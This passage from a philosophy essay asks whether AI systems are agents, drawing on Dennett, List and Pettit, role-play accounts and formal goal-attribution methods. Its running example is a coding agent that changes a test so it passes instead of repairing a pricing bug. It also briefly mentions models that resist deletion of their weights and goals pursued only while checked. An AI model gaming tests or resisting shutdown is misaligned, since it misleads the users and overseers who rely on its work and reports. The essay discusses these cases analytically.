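Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps are connected by much more than the record. A language model stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and these link to its processing of later tokens. Even Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, uses 64,000 of these links to predict what follows the 101st token (8 per layer for each of the 100 earlier positions, across 80 layers). Some of the links seem to carry plans. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet about the carrot, they kept "rabbit" available until the model reached the end of the line.

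If a different model takes over after the words "His hunger", it can't use the old model's stored results, so it reads the text from the beginning and computes its own. It might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models contains one mind after another, so they prefer instances to Chalmers's threads. If the same model moves to another machine, it also recomputes its results from the text, but they come out almost exactly as before, including the plan. Beckmann and Butlin think one individual could survive this move.

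This is a good reply to Birch, and it also explains what went wrong at the shop. Both instances used the same weights, but the afternoon instance had only two sentences to work from and couldn't reconstruct a plan they didn't mention. Congdon, by contrast, thinks threads are extremely short, if they exist at all, because he expects that one could alternate between two models at every token and still get coherent text. But coherent text doesn't require a continuing plan, since two people can take turns adding words to a story without either knowing how it will end.

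### Is the character only a role?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a more sceptical account, in which a developer's instructions describe a helpful assistant and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. The paper compares the model to an improviser because it doesn't settle on a single character beforehand.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that is supposed to be thinking of an object will answer your questions consistently, and if you give up, it will name an object that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" both times. So the chatbot had not picked an object, and Shanahan and colleagues think it hasn't picked a character either, but keeps a range of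 possible characters open, which the conversation narrows down.

On this account, a character may appear to have goals, but the model that produces it has none, so it isn't playing the character for purposes of its own. Shanahan and colleagues write that a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act for itself".

They see a difficulty with this themselves. Once a system can send email, they say, the difference between playing the part of something that acts for itself and really acting for itself "starts to look a little moot". For practical purposes they are right, since the shop's customers pay £14 either way. It is less clear that real effects turn a role into an agent, since a flood has real effects and is not an agent. If an actor playing a thief walks off with your wallet, he has stolen it, but this is because the actor meant to keep it, whatever his character intended. A better reason to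 think that the role acts would be that it steadily controls what happens, so that the system picks steps that suit the assistant's task, detects when one fails, and tries another.

The twenty-questions example also fits a coding agent less well than a chatbot, because coding agents write down their plans. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a system could similarly write down its object where the user can't see it. Their account also describes models without reinforcement learning, and later training is meant to make the assistant the character the model usually plays.

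Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think the character itself could have a mind. They imagine Roberta playing a Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The other player can predict what the Queen will do from her dislike of bards, or equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the Queen. Roberta's wish and ideas also explain what happens when she drops the part to argue about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the Queen also has a mind.

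They argue that a language model is different because nobody is in Roberta's place. Several models may produce one character, and none of them seems to have a coherent psychology apart from the characters. So if we need beliefs and desires to explain the conversation, they must belong to the character. This argument relies on interpretivism. Without it, the absence of a player supports Shanahan and colleagues just as well, since we could conclude that the Queen's lines are there but nobody is saying them.

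Keeling and Street also think a character can survive a change of model, as long as the new model can carry it on. They mention the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, who is a series of men using the same name and manner. A merchant who wanted his cargo back would still have to find out which of those men took it. Sharing a character isn't enough to make someone the source of a particular act. Keeling and Street also require a character's later mental states to build on its earlier ones, and very little of this happened when the afternoon instance read its note.

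### One character across many conversations

Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that some characters are more stable than improvised parts. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In one model, 4 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, compared with 8 and 19 in the other two. The main dimension ran from roles similar to the trained assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. In one long conversation that led a model to claim that it was conscious, its activity moved steadily away from the assistant's end. When the researchers limited this shift, the model no longer made those claims.

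In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and kept its text the same, but altered the model's stored results for its own earlier replies. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials with the original results and a "language model" in all ten with the altered ones. So a character depends partly on internal states that carry over from one reply to the next. These results are preliminary and come from a few fairly small models.

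If characters are this distinct, one might count minds by character. Beckmann and Butlin consider two such views: that each instance contains a new mind whenever its character changes, and that one assistant exists wherever the model is behaving as the assistant. They illustrate the second view with Chanda, an engineer in the series *Pantheon*, whose captors run several copies of his uploaded mind at once. We might say that every copy is Chanda, even though none of them knows about the others.

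On that view, the same assistant planned the repair in the morning and changed the test in the afternoon. But it could also believe both that the postage charge has gone up and that it hasn't, because two users told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin say this may be no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. I find this reply less convincing for actions. If one instance keeps changing the test and another keeps changing it back, it is hard to see them as a single agent, since nothing learned from one edit affects the other.

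### Asking the system what it is

Asking a model which of these things it is seems unreliable, given an experiment described in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026). The researchers trained versions of five models on different definitions of what they were. One defined the model as its weights together with the tools, access and memory it acted through, and another as its weights alone. Versions trained on the broader definition rejected deleting their weights in 19% to 70% of responses. In four of the five models, they did so less often than versions trained to identify with their weights alone. If a few sentences of training can change what a model treats as itself, its answer is poor evidence of which candidate is an agent.

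What a system writes about itself can also differ from what guides its behaviour. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes a system's self-description, such as "I am FinanceBot", from the goals and plans that constrain what it does, and both from details such as memory slots and tool permissions. The afternoon instance might write "I'm still working on the postage fault" although it had never received the plan to fix it.

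### Acting together with people

Van Lier's suggestion that the agent includes the user comes from Nyholm (2017). *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* discusses self-driving cars and military robots. Nyholm accepts that these machines have fairly sophisticated forms of agency but denies that they act independently of people. Because people start, supervise and manage them, he treats their agency as part of a collaboration. He hopes this will ease the worry that nobody is responsible when such a machine kills someone.

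This account leaves open whether the agent is an instance, a character or an equipped system, because Nyholm treats the machine as one member of a collaboration and any of these could be that member. Someone can also supervise without collaborating. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs each want to get it down and know that the other does. If the coding agent can't share an aim in this way, the user may be using it as an instrument, even if it acts in some simpler sense.

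If the coding agent doesn't act at all, the edit might be something the *user* did. She made the test pass on purpose by typing a request. By the same action, she could have changed the test unintentionally, as the man who turned on the light unintentionally alerted the burglar. We would not usually say this if she had asked a human programmer who then changed the test, because he would have made the change. So we can't first decide that the edit was hers and then conclude that the system isn't an agent.

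### Groups of agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company or a court can be an agent in its own right. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. One of their examples is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised so that its judgements are consistent with one another.

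The way groups vote makes this harder than it sounds. Imagine three instances reviewing the shop's code under a rule that they should update the test only if the postage charge has gone up and the website tells customers about it:

| | Has the charge gone up? | Does the website say so? | Update the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance B | Yes | No | No |
| Instance C | No | Yes | No |
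| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each instance is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. The group could avoid this by voting only on the conditions and then applying the rule to the results. It would then update the test, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. The group's judgement can therefore differ from that of most of its members, which is one reason List and Pettit treat a group's attitudes as its own.

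A set of coordinating AI agents could in principle qualify as an agent. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop announcement from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that people create and shape companies too, so being made by people would not rule such a group out. The group would need a shared record of its conclusions, a way to notice when they conflict, and a procedure that changes what its members do as a result. The instances that rewrote Bun had some of this, but they depended on Sumner for their goal and for changes to their instructions, so a group that kept itself working toward its goal would have to include him.

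The companies List and Pettit describe are also made up of people, who are already agents. If no single instance has beliefs, any beliefs the group has would have to come from how it is organised. This is conceivable, since brain cells don't have beliefs either, but a voting procedure is far simpler than a brain. If every instance has the same weights and reads the same text, they may all agree, and then there is little reason to credit the group with a view of its own.

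### Several agents or none?

Barandiaran and Almendros argued that a language model isn't an agent, in part because it is hard to say what the individual would be. But having several candidates doesn't show that there is no agent. When a courier delivers a parcel, the courier and the firm both deliver it. In the same way, "the AI system changed the test" might be true of both the afternoon instance and the equipped system it belongs to.

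There may be an agent even when it is unclear how many there are. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, researchers flashed a picture of a spoon to one side of such a patient's vision. She would say she had seen nothing, but her left hand would pick out a spoon from a set of objects. Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in such a patient. But picking out the spoon was unlike a reflex, such as a sleeper's arm rising when someone tickles her, even if it is unclear who or what picked it out.

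These comparisons only remove an objection, because we already know that couriers and patients act, and we are still trying to find out whether AI systems do. Worse, perhaps no candidate has everything an agent needs. The weights have lasting dispositions but don't respond to events, the instance responds to events but soon ends, and the note lasts but does nothing by itself. Combining the beliefs of one, the persistence of another and the effects of a third doesn't yet describe an agent.

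The equipped system contains all of these parts, but so would a system made up of the coding agent and the user's kettle. The parts must work together to count as one agent. The user could test this by adding the missing plan to the note and running the afternoon's work again. If the new instance repairs the calculation and updates the note when it finds out more, the note is working something like a memory. If the instance changes the test regardless of what is in the note, the note is no more part of the agent than any other file in the folder.

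## Is a system an agent if it is best described as one?

Suppose the shop's user knows nothing about the model's internal states, but can predict most of what the coding agent will do by assuming that it wants tests to pass and believes what it reads in the files. Interpretivists hold that if such predictions succeed widely enough, the system has those beliefs and desires, because having them is just being predictable in this way. It could then act in the sense of the standard conception. Daniel Dennett did more than anyone to develop this approach, and computer scientists have since tried to make it precise enough to use in calculations.

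### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, he would use the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle, but there are far too many signals, so people mostly take the physical stance towards breakdowns, for example when they predict that a computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, he would follow the program's instructions and assume that each part does its job, whatever it is made of.

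In 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complicated for their own designers to predict from how they were built. An opponent does better to work out the best move, given the position and the goal of checkmate, and expect the computer to make it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. If the computer's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, the opponent expects the computer to move the queen there, even though he has never seen the program's code.

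Someone who uses the intentional stance to predict a chess program's move may be wrong even if nothing is broken, because the program may be badly designed and miss a threat. The intentional stance also gives less exact predictions than the design or physical stance would. Dennett later said that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

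The same person can use all three stances on one machine, depending on whether she is playing against it, redesigning it or repairing it. In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance "pragmatic", and his definition of an intentional system required only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. So far, the user's success with the coding agent shows only that she has found a convenient way to talk about it.

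### From useful predictions to real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a reason to think that such descriptions can also be true. Dennett prints a picture of 900 dots in which each row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on. Sending the picture one dot at a time takes 900 bits, but a much shorter message can describe the stripes. If random errors change some dots, the message can describe the stripes and list the exceptions. As the errors increase, the list grows until the message is no shorter than sending every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

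He then applies the test to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and any other square will be off. This rule determines everything that happens, yet in principle one could build a computer out of moving groups of squares and have it play chess. One estimate is that a machine of this general kind would take ten trillion squares, which would need a screen about three kilometres wide if each square were a millimetre across.

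An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every square at every step. But if she knew which groups of squares stood for which chess moves, she could work out White's best move and predict the squares that stand for it. She might sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but she would save an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks her description captures a real pattern in the grid.

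Dennett says the same about people. Robert Nozick objected that beings who could calculate the path of every particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to anyone. As *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains, Dennett replied that such beings would miss something real. Suppose a shop tells a customer that her parcel is ready. She may walk, cycle, take the bus, or send a friend if she is ill. The beings could calculate each journey without seeing why they all end at the shop.

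According to Dennett, beliefs of this kind can also be causes. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and what readers take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the letters. This matters for agency because the causal theory requires beliefs and desires to cause actions. Jerry Fodor thought that predictions from beliefs work because there are corresponding structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small processes could produce the pattern without any of them matching a particular belief. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks for both kinds of evidence in language models, examining their internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.

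### Pattern or convenient fiction?

A fictionalist can accept that describing the coding agent as wanting things is useful and still deny that it wants anything. Mallory (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Similarly, sailors used to navigate as if the stars were fixed to a sphere that turned around the Earth, and their predictions were excellent even though no such sphere existed.

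Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but which physicists have good reason to talk about. He contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless to science. He also contrasts describing people in terms of beliefs with astrology. Astrologers think they see elaborate patterns in events, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

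The sailors' sphere is a harder case than astrology because it did support good predictions. Dennett could say that the pattern in how the stars appear to move is real, and that the mistake was to add a solid object that the pattern doesn't require. The dispute with fictionalists is then about whether saying that a system "wants" or "believes" something also adds more than the pattern in its behavior requires. If wanting requires a feeling, or a particular kind of structure inside the system, then successful prediction doesn't show that the coding agent wants anything. If it requires neither, the fictionalist seems to have no reason to call the agent's wants a fiction.

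Millhouse (2021) thinks it remains unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. Suppose someone claims that clouds are playing chess, and produces a dictionary that pairs each cloud with a move. If every new cloud needs a new entry, the pattern comes from the dictionary rather than the clouds. By contrast, one fixed scheme could translate every chess game played in the Game of Life.

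This test also helps to separate whether a system is an agent from whether "agent" is a convenient word for it. Van Lier (2023), in *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, argues that "agent" is the term with the most explanatory power for systems that take an active part in research. A microscope only helps a scientist to observe, but researchers are developing systems that detect errors in a quantum computer and correct them during the experiment. Scientists need a word for this difference, but they could choose "agent" as the best one available and still mean it partly as a metaphor.

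### What does ChatGPT want?

Interpretivism is also called interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) states it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. The paper's main evidence about language models concerns new names. Suppose a model makes up a name for a fault in the shop's program and keeps using it for that fault. Earlier human usage can't explain what the name refers to, because nobody had used it before. The paper argues that if interpretationism is true, cases like this are evidence that the model has intentions. So anyone who thinks interpretationism *might* be true should become a little more confident that the model has intentions.

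Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. For an interpretationist, ChatGPT's desires are the ones that, together with suitable beliefs, best explain what it writes across many conversations.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a cake recipe and mentions that her son is allergic to nuts. If ChatGPT wants to be helpful, we can predict that it will leave out the almonds. Dung would attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately, but we can't use that goal to predict the recipe until we know which text is likely to come next, and the easiest way to find out is probably to ask what a helpful assistant would write. A desire for approval would explain the missing almonds as well as a desire to help. To tell the two desires apart, we would need other conversations, such as one in which a man proudly describes a terrible business plan. ChatGPT would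 warn him if it wanted to help, and perhaps praise the plan if it wanted his approval.

Interpretationists hold that ChatGPT really has whatever desires best explain its conversations. Someone who doubts this can use the same method but speak only of what ChatGPT quasi-believes, as Chalmers does.

### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that seems to show that behaving like an agent isn't enough to be one. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in the machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It talks as well as a person, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster. But if beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, the machine seems to have as many as we do.

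Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if there were only ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, it would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Interpretivists can say that our intuitions about such a machine are weak evidence. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, since interpretivism is meant to explain what it is to have a belief.

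Interpretivists might instead reply that the pattern is real but belongs to the programmers, who worked out all the answers. Similarly, a recording of a chess game contains a pattern of clever play, but the recording isn't playing chess. This reply seems right, but interpretivists who accept it concede that agency depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. They therefore need some condition on what happens inside the system.

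Language models could probably meet a modest condition of this kind. They have too few weights to store every conversation, so they have to work out responses to new remarks. Researchers have also found states inside them with some features of belief. Block's machine is therefore a bigger problem for interpretivism as a general theory than for the claim that language models have beliefs.

### Attributing goals to stones and strangers

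Another objection is that attributing goals is too easy, since one could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, answer that this wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case. "If it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so we gain little by mentioning a goal. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. It can play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

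Anyone can attribute a goal to anything, but the attribution has to describe the thing better than the alternatives do. On this view, a thermostat is hardly an agent at all. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes a more relaxed approach, which it calls "as-if" agency. It argues that people who study agency shouldn't ignore thermostats, even if thermostats lack something that true agents have.

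Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, argues that taking the intentional stance helps us predict a system only if we already know which goals it is likely to have. In chess, the rules supply the goal. When Dennett predicts that a mouse will avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with the cheese, he relies on what we know about mice. We have no such knowledge about a network with a trillion parameters. We could assume that its goals resemble ours, but we wanted a theory of agency to tell us whether that assumption is justified.

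Dennett argued in 1971 that if we landed on a planet of strange creatures and had reason to think they had evolved, we could assume that they sought what they needed to survive and reproduce. Training might similarly tell us what an AI system is likely to seek. But it is a less reliable guide than it looks, because a network can come to aim at something that was only correlated in training with what its developers wanted, such as passing tests.

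We could also watch the system for a long time and infer its goals, but the same behaviour always fits many goals. If the coding agent has made every test pass so far, it may always want tests to pass, or only while someone is checking. We have to decide beforehand which of these goals is more plausible. Ngo's objection shows that the intentional stance can't discover goals without such prior assumptions. It doesn't show that an attribution is false when we have good evidence for it.

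### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders's 2004 criteria for agency don't mention beliefs or desires. Before applying them, one states a level of abstraction, which is a list of the features to be observed. For example, a house buyer might consider the price and number of bedrooms, while a surveyor looks at damp and cracks.

At the chosen level, the system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment affect each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

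Suppose a program sorts email and learns from the user's corrections. If we observe only the messages, the corrections and where each message ends up, the program is adaptable, because after a few corrections it treats the same message differently. If we can also see its code, we find a single unchanging rule for adjusting stored numbers, so at this level of description the program isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept both verdicts, because they think the question can be answered only for a stated level.

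The shop's coding agent is interactive because it edits files and reads the results. It is autonomous because it keeps working between messages from the user, and adaptable because a saved note can change how it handles the next job. It meets all three conditions if we observe requests, edits, tests and notes, but it is not adaptable if we observe the fixed weights and the code that runs them.

Floridi and Sanders would ask anyone choosing a level to say what it is for, rather than pick whichever level gives the answer she wants. A user who wants to know how the coding agent will treat her files, for example, has little reason to describe it weight by weight. As with List's levels of description, finding fixed rules in the code doesn't show that the system isn't an agent at a higher level.

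### Calculating the probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by saying which output it gives for each input, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. If both kinds of description start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

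Imagine a robot that carries post around an office. At each of five junctions it can turn left or right, and each time it takes the turning that leads to the post room. Suppose that a robot trying to reach the post room would take the correct turning with probability 0.9, because it occasionally makes mistakes, and that a device with no goal would take it with probability 0.5.

- The probability of all five turnings is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, for the agent.
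- It is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for the device.
- The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or about 0.95.

Now suppose the only alternative is a device that has memorised the routes and takes each of these turnings with probability 0.95. It would take all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The probability of "agent" then falls to 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.774), or about 0.43, even though the robot has done the same thing in both calculations.

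Orseau and colleagues give longer descriptions less weight at the start. Otherwise the method would seem useless, since someone can always invent a device that has memorised whatever happened. In one version, each extra bit in a device's description halves its weight. If the memorising device therefore gets only 1/32 of the total weight for devices, and the device that turns at random gets the rest, the probability of "agent" rises to about 0.92. A list of routes also gets longer with every new route, whereas "it is trying to reach the post room" stays the same length. As in Dennett's account of patterns, the description in terms of a goal is preferred because it compresses the data.

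A device description is harder to rule out if it contains a general program for working out the best way to reach any goal. Adding that program takes a fixed number of bits, so if only length counts, describing the robot as an agent can be better than describing it as a device by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider also counting the time it takes to compute each description. They suggest that the starting probabilities could depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

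They tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured "device" by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by about 900 to one. The calculation also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, so the method doesn't require an agent to be perfectly rational.

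In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. "Agent" fitted much better than "device" if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals, but "device" fitted better if each agent had to keep a single goal. The result therefore depended on what sorts of agent the researchers had thought to include. They had also supplied the list of four goals, which is the kind of prior knowledge Ngo says we lack for large networks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. It reports experiments in more complex environments, using a method that also takes account of how the system works inside.

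### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, "It is trying to stop the water" fits its behaviour perfectly. But the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, and nobody thinks it is an agent. The method also has trouble with very simple choices, because no goal can describe a single left or right turn more briefly than "left" or "right".

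Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9, and the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left only 30%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times out of four, it would do better to head left, since it would then usually end up on the right. A mouse that learns about the change and heads left counts as an agent, because it adapts its behaviour to what its actions lead to.

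A researcher can find out which result the mouse is after by breaking the connection between the results. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, a mouse that wanted cheese would stop caring which way it slipped. Similarly, the shop's user could tell the coding agent that the test now reads from an old copy of the program, so passing it no longer shows anything about what customers pay. If the agent still works just as hard to make the test pass, passing looks like its aim rather than just a means to correct prices.

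A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Such a system usually stops learning when training ends, so the training process is an agent and the finished system generally isn't.

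The coding agent may be an exception, even though its weights stay fixed while it works. If the user tells it that two commands have swapped effects, it can use the other command. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be aware of the change, and a language model, unlike a thermostat, can learn of many changes by being told about them.

This definition rules out the rock, but it may not rule out Block's machine. If someone mentioned during the conversation that the ice had become slippery, the machine would look up a sensible reply about heading left. Testing what a system *would* do is more demanding than recording what it did, but it is still a test of behaviour. If Block's machine is not an agent, a definition of agency has to include how the system arrives at its answers.

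### Is agency relative, like velocity?

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes in a model. In one example, a learning system has one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how good they will be. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. Their method also treats a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent, a result they regard as a mistake to be corrected.

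Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this sort of dependence is unavoidable. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat adaptation as a separate condition. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of the conditions requires a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the whole set of commitments a reference frame.

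- **Boundary.** If a man feels his way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of him or as part of his surroundings.
- **Source.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causes we include in our model.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some principle to exclude goals like these.
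- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if any change of output counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in its rule counts.

They conclude that agency is frame-dependent, though they offer a philosophical argument for this and not a formal proof.

In physics, a fact can depend on the frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are true. Some judgments about agency seem to be similar. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt to a rewired heater, but the thermostat together with its designers does, so the disagreement ends once we specify which system we mean.

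Other parts of the argument don't show that agency is relative even in this sense. Whether to include the stick is a choice about which system to discuss. A suitcase is heavier with the books in it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective. Barandiaran and colleagues would also deny that we choose the boundary of a living cell, because the cell makes its own membrane. And what counts as adaptation depends partly on what we mean by the word, just as people who agree on a woman's height can disagree about whether she counts as "tall".

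A frame can also be mistaken, which suggests that the choice isn't entirely free. Kenton and colleagues say that if a system's real goal is missing from the model, their method will instead label something that leads to it as the goal. Adding the missing variable corrects an error. Similarly, the idea that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock fits everything the rock does but predicts nothing we didn't already know. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, but leave open which basis is right. If we do choose frames by their predictive power, whether a system is an agent will depend partly on how well describing it as one predicts its behavior, which nobody chooses.

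The comparison with velocity is weakest where two good descriptions conflict. Physicists have a rule for converting velocities from one frame to another. Donald Davidson thought rival interpretations of a person were similarly harmless, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett disagreed, because two interpretations might both predict someone's behavior well in the long run and still give different predictions in important cases.

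Suppose the shop's user thinks the coding agent wants tests to pass, and her colleague thinks it wants the user to be satisfied. Each correctly predicts what it will do on nine jobs in ten, but they are wrong about different jobs, and neither can improve her predictions by borrowing from the other. Dennett thinks there might then be no deeper fact about which of them is right about what the agent wants. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in principle.

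That further doubt doesn't follow from the two women's disagreement. They can rerun old jobs with one thing changed, or ask a researcher to look inside the model, and this may show that one of them was right. Even if it doesn't, they disagree only about which goal the agent has, since both predict its behavior by attributing a goal to it. To challenge their shared view that it has a goal, someone would have to predict its behavior at least as well, and as simply, without attributing one.

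## Can attributing agency replace an account of what agents are?

Some philosophers, sociologists and lawyers think we should ask when to treat a system as an agent, and that we can manage without an account of what agents are. Someone with a view like this might say that the shop's user and her colleague can stop arguing about what the coding agent really wants, because they already agree about which files to lock and which jobs to check by hand, and nothing else about the question matters.

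### Three claims about attribution

One claim is that attribution is *evidence* of agency. If most people who work with a system come to describe it as trying to do things, perhaps it is trying to. Likewise, if everyone at a party thinks two guests are sisters, they probably are. But that belief doesn't make them sisters, and they could turn out to be unrelated.

A much stronger claim is that attribution *makes* something an agent. Some things do work this way. A £10 note, for example, is money only because people accept it as money. Interpretivists don't go this far, because they require a system's behaviour to fit an interpretation, whether or not anyone ever interprets it.

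One can also claim that attributing agency to a system serves our purposes whether or not the system is an agent. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1893, when it had to decide whether imported tomatoes were subject to the duty on vegetables. The court accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but ruled that it was a vegetable under the tariff because people eat tomatoes with dinner and not as dessert.

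The case for giving up the metaphysical question relies on this last claim:

1. We attribute agency for practical purposes, such as predicting behaviour, holding someone responsible, and deciding whose interests to consider.
2. For these purposes we need only public criteria, which people can agree on and apply without knowing what agents are.
3. Such criteria exist.
4. So we can drop the metaphysical question.

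This argument won't persuade someone who wants to know what agents are purely out of curiosity. But many people who ask whether AI systems are agents have practical reasons, and if the argument works, they have been asking the wrong question. The second premise has to be true for each purpose separately, because a criterion that is good enough for predicting what something will do may not be good enough for deciding whether we can wrong it.

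### Versions of the view

In *Artificial Systems*, Tollon argues that agency is something we ascribe, not something "out there" in the world for us to discover, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. He would rather ask how AI systems ought to fit into our lives than look for metaphysical criteria they might meet.

According to the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Metaphysics of Agency* (2024), Sadjad Soltanzadeh proposes that agents are things that have an impact, and that they have more agency when they have that impact in more influential ways. On this view, an ultrasound scanner is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when another doctor ignores them. A die is an agent if you use it to decide what to wear. A hermit on a remote planet isn't one, however much he thinks, because he plays no part in anything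 we do. Soltanzadeh is designing a concept for people who govern technology, not claiming to have discovered what agency truly is. He wants it to explain cases such as a commander who follows every recommendation a targeting system makes and so has less influence than the system.

Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, says that AI agents exist only according to a fiction. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the rules of their game allow them to step only on the cushions. Fisher thinks that developers similarly write a story about a fictional individual when they give a system a persona, goals and limits. The story can still convey truths, as a historical novel does. Whether the AI agent is responsible for something depends on what the story includes, and the story may make the developer or the user responsible instead.

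Fisher therefore answers the metaphysical question by denying that there are any AI agents. A fictionalist can't say that the shop's coding agent acts only in fiction without a view on whether it really acts, and so still needs some account of what real agents are.

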